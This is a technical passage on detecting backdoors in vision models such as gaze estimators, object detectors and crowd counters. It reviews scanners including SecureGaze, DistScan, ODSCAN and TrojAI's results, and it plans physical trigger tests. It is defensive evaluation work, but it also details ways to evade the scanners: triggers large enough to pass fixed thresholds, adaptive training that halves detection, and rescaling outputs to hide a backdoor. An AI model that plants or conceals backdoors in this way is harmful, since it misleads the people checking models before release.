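The tape experiment measured whether an object activates a known backdoor, whereas a scanner test measures whether software can find an unknown one using only the model file and some clean images. Du and colleagues describe SecureGaze as effective against six digital and physical attacks, but they do not report whether a scanner flagged the tape model. They only repaired that model, which they already knew had a backdoor.

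The two measurements can give different results. A scanner may flag a model whose trigger is too faint for any camera to capture. It may also pass a model that responds to a large object, because SecureGaze, like DRMGuard, flags a model only if the reconstructed change is small. In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the threshold was a total change of about 2,710. If a face 15 centimetres wide fills that image, a 4-centimetre square of tape covers about 60 by 60 pixels. If the tape brightens each colour value by 0.4, the total change is 4,320, so SecureGaze would pass the model if it reconstructed the trigger accurately. A 2.7-centimetre square would produce a total change of about 1,920, which is below the threshold. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a large trigger may defeat their fixed threshold.

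### What SecureGaze adds to DRMGuard

SecureGaze uses essentially the same variance-based reconstruction as DRMGuard, including the feature angles and the attention weighting. It mainly adds a larger test. For each of two datasets, Du and colleagues trained 20 clean models and, for each of five digital attacks, 20 backdoored models, for a total of 40 clean and 200 backdoored models.

| Dataset | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
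|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | 100 of 100 | 3 of 20 |
| GazeCapture | 99 of 100 | 2 of 20 |

The paper's average accuracies of 92.5 and 94.5 per cent count every clean model five times, once for each attack. In the raw counts, which are easier to interpret, the scanner missed one backdoored model in 200 and wrongly flagged one clean model in eight.

Du and colleagues set the 3 per cent threshold by running the search on ten clean MPIIFaceGaze models and taking the value two standard deviations below the average change. If the changes follow a normal distribution, as they assume, only about 2 per cent of clean models should fall below the threshold, but 15 per cent did on the same dataset. Ten models are too few to estimate such a rare outcome well, and a threshold set from five reference models would be even more uncertain.

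The SecureGaze paper uses a 5 per cent threshold for head pose, without explaining the choice. With that threshold, SecureGaze sorted all 40 models correctly on each of two head-pose datasets. A counting model would need its own threshold.

The SecureGaze paper's explanation of the scanner's errors doesn't fit its own detection rule. The paper attributes missed backdoors to searches that minimised the image change instead of making the outputs agree. But SecureGaze flags a model when that change is small, so such a search should produce a false alarm.

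SecureGaze did worse against an attacker who knows how it works. Du and colleagues simulated this attacker by training models with an extra term that keeps the feature angles varied on triggered images. At the stronger of two settings, scanner accuracy fell from 92.5 to 67.5 per cent. If the same three clean models caused the false alarms, the scanner missed ten of the 20 backdoored ones. Du and colleagues consider this attack ineffective because its attack error rose from 1.5 to 10.8 degrees. However, the triggered predictions were still 12.8 degrees from the true gaze on average, which is unsafe in a driver monitor even if the attacker can no longer choose the exact direction.

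### What a camera does to a trigger

Distance determines how many pixels a trigger covers. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 30-centimetre shirt logo is about 50 pixels wide at 10 metres and 12 at 40 metres. If the software shrinks the image to half its width before counting, the logo's width falls to about 25 and 6 pixels. Turning a flat object 60 degrees away from the camera also halves its apparent width.

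Lighting and printing change a trigger's colours. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues, who planted backdoors in depth models, printed a white patch, photographed it and gave the digital trigger the colour the camera recorded. They repeated this five times.

Video compression tends to discard faint detail, so the barely visible stripes that the Delft networks learned might not survive it. Solid patches survive compression better. When Guo and colleagues compressed triggered images to 60 per cent of their original quality, the backdoor stayed strong while ordinary depth estimates became much worse.

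Cropping can leave a digital trigger with no clear physical equivalent. In some of SecureGaze's digital tests, the trigger was a red patch in the bottom-right corner of the face image. A gaze system crops the image around the face, so the corner doesn't correspond to a fixed place in the room. An object would have to move with the head to stay in the corner, as tape on the skin does. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of cropping on a regression backdoor.

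Guo and colleagues' simulations show how far a test on unaltered images can mislead. They measured the share of the target vehicle's pixels for which the model estimated roughly the right depth, so a low share means the attack works. For one model trained with an ordinary patch, the share was 38 per cent on unaltered triggered images. It rose to 67 per cent when they moved the patch elsewhere on the vehicle, and to 88 per cent in simulated snow, which nearly cancelled the attack. They trained another model on patches they had rotated, resized, recoloured and covered with artificial weather. Its share was 27 per cent on unaltered images and only 34 per cent in snow.

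Nobody appears to have published a physical backdoor test of a counting model. Apart from the tape experiment, the strongest physical test on a regression model is also by Guo and colleagues, who stuck a printed patch to the back of a real vehicle. The patch shifted the estimated depth by 10.2 to 13.9 across four models, and simulated frost, fog or snow reduced those shifts by 9 to 35 per cent. The paper doesn't give the units of the shifts or the number of vehicles or photographs. The result shows that a printed trigger can still activate a backdoor in a depth model when photographed, but not how reliably.

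### How much the trigger's appearance and the scene matter

Research on object detectors covers a wider range of conditions. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to miss anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They tested the shirt in 19 phone videos with about 11,800 frames.

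With the bear visible, one detector, YOLO-V3, missed the wearer in 98 per cent of frames on average. When the wearer's back was turned, the backdoor worked in only 5 of 661 frames. Wearers of three blue shirts with other patterns went undetected in 0, 0.4 and 14.5 per cent of frames. An evaluator who tried a similar shirt could therefore easily miss the backdoor.

The variety of the poisoned training images also mattered. YOLO-V3's average was 86 per cent before Ma and colleagues added 50 images taken in poor light or from long distances. The extra images raised the result for one video, of a basketball court with more than ten people, from 58 to 100 per cent.

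Results also varied between recordings at the same place. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, largely resisted the attack when Ma and colleagues altered only its training data, missing the wearer in 14 per cent of frames on average. But in three videos from one car-park entrance, the rates were 89, 81 and 5 per cent, so a test with a single recording there could have suggested either that the attack worked or that it failed.

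*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compared digital and physical triggers, using a blue square that makes detectors miss traffic signs. Its strongest attack, in which the attacker also controls training, hid 93 to 98 per cent of signs with digital squares in fixed positions, depending on the detector. With real squares it hid 60 to 85 per cent. The physical photographs came from a separate dataset, so the switch to real squares may not account for the whole drop.

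In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of position by training a detection transformer with a digital patch in the top-left corner, then trying the patch at 144 positions. The attack succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on average, and it also weakened when they resized the patch. They then designed an attack that varies the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training, so a patch that fails in one place doesn't rule out a more carefully planted backdoor.

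### Testing a fixed crowd camera

The tape result doesn't directly apply to a crowd counter. A gaze system crops and resizes the face, so the tape covers about the same share of the picture whether the person leans forward or back. A crowd counter usually processes the whole scene, so a shirt appears only a quarter as wide at 40 metres as it does at 10.

The tape also had to change the result for only one person. A shirt that hides its wearer from a counter lowers a count of 100 to 99, a difference well within the counter's ordinary error. For density-map counters, the evaluator should therefore add up the density in a small window around the wearer as well as over the whole image.

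The camera's height, lens and tilt stay the same, so the evaluator can film with the installed camera and vary the rest.

| What to vary | Conditions to include |
|---|---|
| Place in the scene | Near, middle and far; centre and edges |
| Direction of the object | Facing the camera, sideways, turned away |
| Number of objects | One wearer, or a group in the same clothes |
| Crowd | Sparse and dense, with people partly hiding the object |
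| Light and weather | Sun, dusk, night mode, rain |
| Video processing | The compression, resizing and cropping used in operation |
| Appearance | The suspected trigger, and similar objects in other colours or patterns |

Filming every combination of three places, three directions, three kinds of light, two crowd sizes and two objects takes 108 recordings, or 54 minutes at 30 seconds each. Repeating the recordings with different people and on different days adds more evidence than taking more frames from the same clip.

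Because the crowd moves, the evaluator can't film identical scenes with and without the object. Running each recording through the candidate and the reference models partly avoids this problem, since they all process the same crowd. The evaluator still has to count people in selected frames by hand to tell which model is wrong.

The evaluator also needs to decide which objects to try. A digital sweep or a reconstructed trigger can suggest shapes and colours, but the overlays that worked best on crowd counters covered the whole image. Rain or streaks on the camera's housing can do this, but a shirt can't. Nobody appears to have tested whether real rain activates a backdoor planted with artificial rain. If it does, the counter could miss most of a crowd on any wet day, even with no attacker present.

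## Checking outputs on clean images with DistScan

DistScan, a method for object detectors published in August 2026, tries to detect backdoors without needing the trigger by examining a model's outputs on clean images. In contrast, a sweep or a reconstruction works only if it comes close to the trigger, and a filmed test works only if someone brings the right object.

Training on poisoned and clean images adjusts the same weights, so what a network learns from one group can affect its outputs on the other. Suppose a trigger makes a detector label everything in a scene as a car. Installing this backdoor may also make the detector slightly more likely to predict "car" when the trigger is absent. If the change is too small to alter the final detections, accuracy stays normal. But detectors also make thousands of low-confidence predictions that users never see, and DistScan checks these for traces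 of the backdoor.

### From raw predictions to a score

The software that processes a detector's output discards nearly everything the network produces. *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, gives the example of SSD, a detector that proposes 8,732 boxes for a 300-by-300-pixel image. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, about eight boxes remain on average. The confidence cut-off is usually 0.05, and two boxes with the same label count as duplicates if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover.

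DistScan collects the predicted boxes before the software removes duplicates, and keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.0005, a hundredth of the usual cut-off. It calculates each class's share of these boxes and compares the shares with those in the training annotations, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. DistScan flags the model if the divergence is above a threshold.

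For training shares p and predicted shares q, with m the midpoint between them for each class, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m).

It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no class in common.

For example, the training annotations of a street detector might be 50 per cent people, 30 per cent cars and 20 per cent bicycles. The table shows the raw predictions of two models trained for this task.

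| | People | Cars | Bicycles | Divergence from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training annotations | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model A | 52% | 29% | 19% | 0.0003 |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.036 |

For model B, the midpoints are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The first sum is 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.3·log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.2), or 0.161 − 0.125 + 0 = 0.036. The second sum has the same terms in a different order, so the divergence is also 0.036. A threshold of 0.01 would flag model B and pass model A. The excess of cars is also a clue to what the backdoor does. In the DistScan experiments, attacks that aimed at a class raised its share of the raw predictions, and attacks that hid a class lowered it.

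DistScan needs more information than an ordinary user sees, though it doesn't need access to the model's weights. An online service normally returns only the final boxes, and a downloaded model may come without its training shares.

Those shares should also come from annotations that the tester trusts. Suppose an attacker relabelled every object as a car in a tenth of the images. If objects are spread evenly across the images, the annotation files will contain 45 per cent people, 37 per cent cars and 18 per cent bicycles. Model B's divergence from these shares is 0.018 instead of 0.036, because the poisoning has also moved the reference towards the attacker's target.

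### Results on 288 models

DistScan's developers tested it on two detectors, YOLOv5, which predicts all its boxes in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages. They trained each detector on COCO, which has 80 classes, and on PASCAL VOC, which has 20. For each of the four combinations of detector and dataset, they trained 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models per attack, 288 models in all.

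The three attacks affect the whole scene. SPONGE fills the image with false detections, BLINDING makes every object disappear, and GMA gives every object a label the attacker chose. The table shows how many of the 18 backdoored models DistScan flagged for each attack.

| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 18 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
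| BLINDING | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| GMA | 18 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The mean accuracy over the 12 comparisons was 96.99 per cent. DistScan detected 204 of the 216 backdoored models and raised one false alarm.

These backdoors were severe, because the developers kept a backdoored model only if its mean average precision (a standard detection score on which 1 is perfect) was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. A backdoor that hides one person in five would leave the triggered score far above 0.05, and might also leave a fainter trace in the raw predictions.

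A second experiment on VOC tested DistScan on another 360 models in 18 further settings. It added two detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, and three more selective attacks, which make a false object appear, relabel objects near the trigger or hide objects of a chosen class. The mean AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.97 in the main test. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how DistScan would perform on an unfamiliar model, although these settings all use the same dataset.

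### Thresholds chosen on the tested models

The developers chose the thresholds for the main test using the same models they were evaluating, and the results show signs of this. For YOLOv5 on COCO, the same 18 clean models appeared in all three comparisons, yet DistScan wrongly flagged one of them in the BLINDING comparison and none in the other two. A clean model's divergence doesn't depend on which attack is being tested, so the threshold presumably changed between attacks. An evaluator who doesn't know the attack can't adjust the threshold that way.

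Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes any score look more accurate than it is. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, even random scores would give the right answer for about 59 per cent of them on average if the tester always used the threshold that worked best.

This probably had little effect on DistScan's detection rates. In 11 of the 12 comparisons there were no false alarms, so the threshold was at least as high as the highest clean score. A tester who had never seen a backdoored model could have set the threshold exactly at that score and caught at least as many backdoored models. In the remaining comparison, the AUC of 0.99 implies that this rule would have missed about three of the 18 backdoored models. The paper's appendix also includes a calibration that uses only clean models, which evaluators should follow.

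The false-alarm rate is less certain. A threshold set at the highest of 18 clean scores can't produce a false alarm among those 18 models, but a new clean model trained in the same way would score above it one time in 19. With five reference models, the rate would be one in six, as in a trigger sweep.

### Two earlier scanners

The developers compared DistScan with two earlier methods. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Liang, 2024) introduced one of them, MIA, which looks for disagreement between the part of a detector that proposes regions and the part that classifies them. MIA can't test YOLOv5, which has no separate proposal stage. On the six Faster R-CNN comparisons, MIA averaged 68.5 per cent and DistScan averaged 95.8 per cent, which is the 27-point lead that the developers advertise.

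MIA's AUC on the SPONGE attack was 0.00 on both datasets, whereas a useless score would give about 0.5. Virtually every backdoored model therefore showed less disagreement between its two parts than every clean model did, which is the opposite of what MIA's rule assumes. DistScan's developers attribute this to scene-wide attacks corrupting both parts at once, which removes the disagreement MIA relies on. A rule that also flagged unusually close agreement might have caught these models, but a tester would have to adopt it before seeing the results.

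The other method, ODSCAN, uses trigger reconstruction. It stamps random patches on or near objects to find the pairs of classes (five by default) that the model confuses most readily. For each pair, it optimises a small polygonal patch. It flags the model if a patch works on at least 60 per cent of the images and the model's confidence in the false label is at least 0.8. In DistScan's main test, ODSCAN flagged no models, clean or backdoored, so its accuracy was 50 per cent in every comparison.

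That is hard to reconcile with the original results. Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN against GMA on 30 backdoored and 30 clean models with three architectures. It caught 29 of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms. DistScan's developers argue that ODSCAN expects one particular class to turn into another and can reconstruct only patches of a single colour. Yet Cheng and colleagues describe a search that optimises the pattern as well as the outline, and in their tests it recovered a hollow circle and a traffic sign. (They had told it the attacker's target class.)

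The two studies used different datasets and triggers, which may explain part of the difference. But ODSCAN passed 216 backdoored models in a row as clean, so it may also have been set up incorrectly. Running the same copy of ODSCAN on models from its original tests would have been a positive control. Without one, DistScan's lead over ODSCAN is weak evidence that DistScan is the better method.

ODSCAN would be a poor choice for crowd counters in any case, because its polygonal outline is designed to exclude triggers that cover the whole image, and those were the ones that worked on CSRNet.

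### The choice of clean images

DistScan works well only when the clean images resemble what the detector's classifier was trained on. The developers compared full photographs with single-object crops resized to a common size. They chose the full photographs either at random or to include ten objects per class. The table shows the mean accuracy over the three attacks.

| Detector and dataset | Random full images | Balanced full images | Single-object crops |
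|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 100% | 100% | 88.89% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 96.30% | 93.52% | 95.37% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.59% | 67.59% | 96.30% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 68.52% | 77.78% | 95.37% |

When DistScan used full images instead of crops, its accuracy for Faster R-CNN on VOC fell from 96.30 to 67.59 per cent. On the SPONGE attack alone, it fell to 55.56 per cent, no better than random numbers would achieve with a well-chosen threshold. The developers think this happens because the second stage of Faster R-CNN learns from regions that the first stage cuts out, so crops are closer to its normal input. YOLOv5, by contrast, learns from whole photographs.

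Balancing the classes made little difference to YOLOv5. Most raw predictions are probably weak guesses that reflect which classes were common in training more than what is in the picture. That would help an outside evaluator, whose images rarely have the same mix of objects as the training data. But all the images in these experiments came from the datasets the detectors were trained on. Photographs from a night camera or an unusual viewing angle could change the weak guesses of a clean model too.

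The confidence cut-off matters just as much. When the developers raised it from 0.0005 to 0.001, accuracy for Faster R-CNN stayed at 96.30 per cent on VOC but dropped from 95.37 to 67.59 per cent on COCO. With no cut-off at all, Faster R-CNN produces the same number of proposals for every class, so the shares are always equal and DistScan can't tell any models apart. YOLOv5 was less sensitive to the cut-off, and its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even at the usual value of 0.05.

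An evaluator therefore has to settle the type of image and the cut-off on positive controls with the same architecture before testing the candidate.

### Why DistScan cannot judge a one-class detector

Many counting systems detect only people. Every raw prediction then belongs to the class "person", and so does every training annotation. Both distributions consist of a single share equal to 1, the midpoint is also 1, and the divergence is

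½ · 1 · log₂(1/1) + ½ · 1 · log₂(1/1) = 0.

This is true of every one-class detector, whether it has a backdoor or not. DistScan would pass all of them.

Class shares do not reflect the total number of predictions, and adding a second class would not fix this. If the street detector made 5,000 raw predictions instead of 10,000, still split 52, 29 and 19 per cent between people, cars and bicycles, its divergence would still be 0.0003. DistScan detected the BLINDING models because their attacks disturbed some classes more than others. A backdoor that affected all classes evenly would not change the shares.

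DistScan could still be useful for a traffic counter that distinguishes cars, buses, lorries and motorcycles. For a person detector, the evaluator could try comparing the number of raw predictions per image, or the spread of their confidence scores, with those of clean reference models. Both comparisons are untested, and they need reference models because training annotations don't show how many low-confidence predictions a normal detector should make.

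### Clean counts from density-map counters

A density-map counter has no class labels or discarded boxes, but its count might still drift towards the attacker's target. Sun and colleagues' crowd-counting experiments include the data to check this. Besides results with the rain trigger, they give clean count ratios for 100 backdoored models on ShanghaiTech B, 20 for each of the five counters. The table shows some of these ratios. All the models in it, except the unpoisoned ones, were trained with the overlay on 10 per cent of the images.

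| Counter | Unpoisoned | Overlay only | Target 0.2 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian Crowd Counting | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CAN | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| SFANet | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| KDMG | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

CSRNet's clean ratio barely changed under any of these targets, but SFANet's rose from 0.99 to 1.17 and 1.23 under the two largest upward targets. The other 98 backdoored models had clean ratios between 0.92 and 1.08, so a rule that flagged every counter below 0.9 or above 1.1 would have caught only those two SFANet models.

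A narrower range would mostly catch harmless differences. SFANet's ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.04 in the overlay-only condition, where all the annotations were correct. The ratio was 1.05 with a target of 0.2, so a model trained to undercount in rain slightly overcounted clean scenes.

A rough calculation shows why the shifts are usually small. As with the small patches, a network that couldn't tell triggered images from clean ones would learn the average of the true and false counts. With 10 per cent poisoning, that gives a clean ratio of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 for a target of 0.2, and 1.2 for a target of 3. With 1 per cent poisoning and a target of 0.2, it gives 0.992. A working backdoor has to tell the two groups apart, so less of the false count should leak into clean scenes. (SFANet's 1.17 and 1.23 are slightly above even the values for complete confusion, although it hit its targets well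 on triggered images. The inflated density maps may have disturbed its training in some other way.)

### The effect of the dataset

The CSRNet results on all four datasets show a slight lean towards the target, but they also show why this lean is hard to use. For each dataset, the table gives the average clean ratio for 16 models with downward targets and the range of clean ratios for four models with upward targets.

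| Dataset | Unpoisoned | Overlay only | Downward targets, average | Upward targets, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.04–1.10 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Venice | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98–1.05 |
| TRANCOS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96–1.00 |

On Venice, all 16 models with downward targets had lower clean ratios than both controls, and all four with upward targets had higher ones. This is unlikely to be chance, so poisoning can affect a model's counts on clean images. CSRNet shows no such pattern on ShanghaiTech B.

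However, the unpoisoned Venice model undercounted by 9 per cent, more than the average downward model did on TRANCOS. An evaluator who expected every clean model to score close to 1 would suspect the wrong model. Venice has only four video sequences, so its test scenes may differ a good deal from its training scenes. This difference, known as data shift, can raise or lower any model's counts on clean images by more than the backdoors did here.

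Comparing the candidate's ratio on the evaluator's images with its ratio on images from the developer's collection can help show whether a low ratio comes from data shift or a general tendency to undercount. If the ratio is 1.00 on the developer's images and 0.85 on the evaluator's, data shift is more likely, because general undercounting should lower both. The comparison requires correct annotations, and some of the developer's counts may be false if the images came from the poisoned source.

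### Checks by count range and scene

An average clean ratio is also easy to correct. The last step of a density-map network can multiply the whole map by a constant, and anyone with access to the weights can change that constant. Dividing SFANet's output by 1.23 would bring its clean ratio to 1.00 and reduce its triggered ratio from 3.03 to about 2.46, so the attack would still be very effective. An honest developer might make the same correction while calibrating the model and accidentally remove this sign of a backdoor.

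One constant can't correct errors that vary with crowd size, so it makes sense to divide the clean images into ranges by true count. In this invented example, the reference column shows the average for several clean models tested on the same 100 images.

| True count | Images | Reference models | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 50 to 200 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Over 200 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
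| All images | 100 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The overall ratios differ by only 0.03, but in the largest crowds the candidate's counts are 23 per cent lower than the references'. A backdoor could cause this if the attacker had poisoned mainly busy scenes, but so could a training set with few large crowds, which is an ordinary form of data shift. Whatever the cause, a counter that misses more than a quarter of a large crowd may be unfit for release.

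Grouping the images by scene can reveal other local errors. For a crowd counter, the most useful groups may be scenes that resemble a plausible trigger, such as wet streets, falling snow, reflections in glass or lamps that shine into the lens. Clean photographs can contain such patterns even though nobody has added anything to them. If the candidate's ratio drops on wet streets but the reference models' ratios don't, the evaluator has a trigger family to try in a sweep.

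Average ratios are noisy for small groups of images. If the ratios of single images have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 20 images has a standard error of 0.056, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. With 100 images, the standard error falls to 0.025. But more images don't reduce the variation between training runs. The clean ratios of the 16 SFANet models with downward targets ranged from 0.93 to 1.08 on the same test images, so the evaluator also needs several reference models to know how much the ratio of a model without a backdoor would vary within each group.

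## The TrojAI programme and the rules for release

The teams that built DRMGuard, SecureGaze and DistScan tested their scanners on models they had trained themselves. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop software that detects backdoors (which TrojAI calls "trojans") in finished models. Research teams wrote the scanners, while separate test teams at NIST (the US standards institute) and other laboratories trained the models.

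TrojAI assumes a buyer who receives a model from an outside supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. That makes it the closest large-scale precedent for a release test, although none of its rounds involved counting.

### How the hidden tests worked

For each round, the test teams trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) put the total at 19,264 models in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Most rounds had a training set of models that anyone could download, plus a test set and a hold-out set that NIST kept private during the round. The second object-detection round, for example, had 121 training models, 185 test models and 180 hold-out models.

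A research team packaged its scanner in a container, a file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded the file to NIST. NIST ran the container on its own machines without an internet connection. The scanner examined one model at a time and returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. Some vision scanners also used a few clean images. The team then received its score and some logs, but not the hidden models. NIST released some of those models after their rounds had ended.

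NIST kept the test models hidden rather than sending them out and asking for answers, because researchers might have inspected difficult models by hand or learned from them what the triggers looked like. Hidden testing also shows whether a scanner runs without its developers there to adjust it.

Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could still tune a scanner to the test set by watching its score. The hold-out set was meant to catch this. After the first round, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams had also met the target on the hold-out models, and concluded that they hadn't overfitted to the test set.

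The test teams also aimed for high accuracy and trained the models to resist adversarial examples, because scanners kept mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors. In some models the trigger worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. To teach a model this, the teams also put the trigger on other classes and left those labels correct. A patch in the wrong place then had no effect. The Delft students' warping models learned to ignore near misses in a similar way.

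This selection probably made the backdoors easier to find than some real ones. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a collection of leftover models, some of which missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. A crowd counter with a weak backdoor, such as the SFANet model that output 0.59 times the true count when the attacker wanted 0.2 times, might not have met such a requirement.

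### From probabilities to a decision

TrojAI first scored scanners by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the scanner gave to the right answer, averaged over models. Lower scores are better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A scanner that gives a model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored scores 0.11 on it if the model is backdoored and 2.30 if it is clean. If the scanner gives a clean model a 0.99 probability of being backdoored, it scores 4.61.

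Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, since one confident mistake could outweigh many correct answers. TrojAI later made AUC its main measure, which depends only on how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

A detector can have a reasonable AUC and a very poor cross-entropy. On the August 2020 image classifiers, one team's trigger reconstruction had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19. It ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities had a far worse cross-entropy than answering 0.5 for every model. As with DRMGuard, the evaluator must still choose a threshold even when the AUC is good.

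The even mix of clean and backdoored models also makes a scanner's alarms more reliable than they would be where backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models with 500 backdoored, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 are backdoored, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so one alarm in 12 is correct. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with it.

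### The tasks, round by round

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial "round0". The table groups them by task and adds the model counts from the final report.

| Task | Rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June, August and December 2020; February 2021; September 2022; June 2024 (repair) | 6,790 |
| Object detection | July 2022; February 2023 | 918 |
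| Text classification, name recognition and question answering | March, April, May and September 2021; January 2022; August 2023 | 6,882 |
| Large language models | April 2024; October 2024 (two rounds, one for repair) | 194 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | December 2022; November 2023; February, March, August and December 2024 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | July and August 2023; September and October 2024 | 1,912 |

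No round on NIST's list is a counting task. The object detection rounds come closest in purpose, because a counter can be built on a detector. Their triggers could make the model delete, add, move or mislabel a box. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the detector miss that zebra but still find the others, which would lower a count by one. Other triggers affected every object of a class, so a detector-based counter could miss everyone in a crowd.

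One round, in October 2024, did have continuous outputs. The models steered a simulated robot by setting the drive of its left and right wheels. Their inputs were lidar readings, which give the distance and direction of nearby objects, instead of camera images. The trigger was a formation of other objects moving beside or behind the robot, and it made the robot head for an obstacle it should have avoided. The round shows that TrojAI's data-poisoning approach extends to continuous outputs. However, the backdoor reversed a goal rather than scaling a number, so the round provides little evidence about backdoors that make a counter report a fifth of the true crowd size.

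A method from an earlier reinforcement-learning round may transfer better. In LavaWorld, a model has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. A team at SRI International measured how small changes to clean observations would affect the model's preferred action and its estimate of future reward. It fed these derivatives to a second network, trained on known clean and backdoored models. The AUC was 0.99, and 0.98 without retuning on a version with randomly placed lava. A program can also compute how small changes to each pixel affect a counting model's total. But SRI trained its scanner on a large set of known models (LavaWorld's public set had 238), and an evaluator would have to train a similar set of counting models to find out whether the method works for them.

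### Results on vision models

The final report describes two main kinds of scanner. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input change, as Neural Cleanse and DRMGuard do. Weight analysis trains a classifier to separate known clean models from known backdoored ones, using either statistics computed from the models' weights or selected weights directly. It does not run the models on any images.

The table gives the highest AUC the report lists for trigger reconstruction in each round. The last column shows the best of seven versions of one weight-analysis method, which fits a linear classifier to the weights.

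| Vision round | Trigger reconstruction | Linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | |
| Object detection, July 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

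Trigger reconstruction stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. Weight analysis was nearly perfect in September 2022 but close to useless five months later. The July 2022 detectors had only two architectures and one dataset, which made it easier to learn what normal weights looked like, while the later round mixed several of each.

Spare capacity may also have played a part. *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* (Majurski, 2023) announced that the new detectors had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO. According to Reese and colleagues, a network much larger than its task requires can contain a backdoor that barely changes the weights. A people counter built on a large general-purpose vision network could have the same problem.

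Weight analysis also takes a lot of computing time if the evaluator has to train the known models. The July 2022 round supplied 144 public detectors. If a crowd counter took three hours to train, training 144 of them would take 18 days on one graphics processor, and the results might not apply to another architecture. Most evaluators would do better to spend that time on a handful of reference models and positive controls.

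ODSCAN, the scanner that flagged nothing in the DistScan comparison, did well in TrojAI. It had an AUC of 0.951 in the 2022 detection round and won the 2023 round with 0.926, compared with about 0.76 for the runner-up. These results make it more likely that something was wrong with ODSCAN's set-up in the DistScan experiments. But TrojAI's patches were polygons, which are what ODSCAN searches for, so it may be worse at finding other triggers.

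NIST also limited running time, allowing ten minutes per detector in 2022. Older methods such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours on average when adapted to object detection. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds, partly because it first picked out the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in a backdoor.

### Scanners that only worked on familiar models

The test teams took the scanners built for each of three image-classification rounds and ran them on the models from the other two. Most scanners did worse on those models than on the ones from their own round. SRI's scanners for the February 2021 round, for example, did well on that round's models but not on those from August or December 2020. Some of another team's scanners transferred better with each new round, so transfer can improve. But going from image classifiers to models that output density maps is a much bigger step than going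 from one of these rounds to another.

The test teams also combined several scanners into ensembles by fitting one formula to all their outputs. One ensemble had a cross-entropy of 0.267 on the August 2020 test models, better than any single scanner, but 0.716 on the hold-out models, slightly worse than always giving a probability of 0.5. The best single scanner on the hold-out set scored 0.383.

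The ensemble's formula was chosen using the test models, much as DistScan's developers chose their thresholds on the models they were testing. An evaluator who tunes DRMGuard's weights or a sweep's thresholds therefore needs to keep some positive controls and reference models out of the tuning.

### Measuring a repair

Late in the programme, TrojAI also tested methods for removing a backdoor. It scored them by "fidelity", the share of the attack that the repair removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it preserves. If a repair cuts attack success from 98 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent, its fidelity is

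(0.98 − 0.20)/0.98 × 0.85/0.90 = 0.75.

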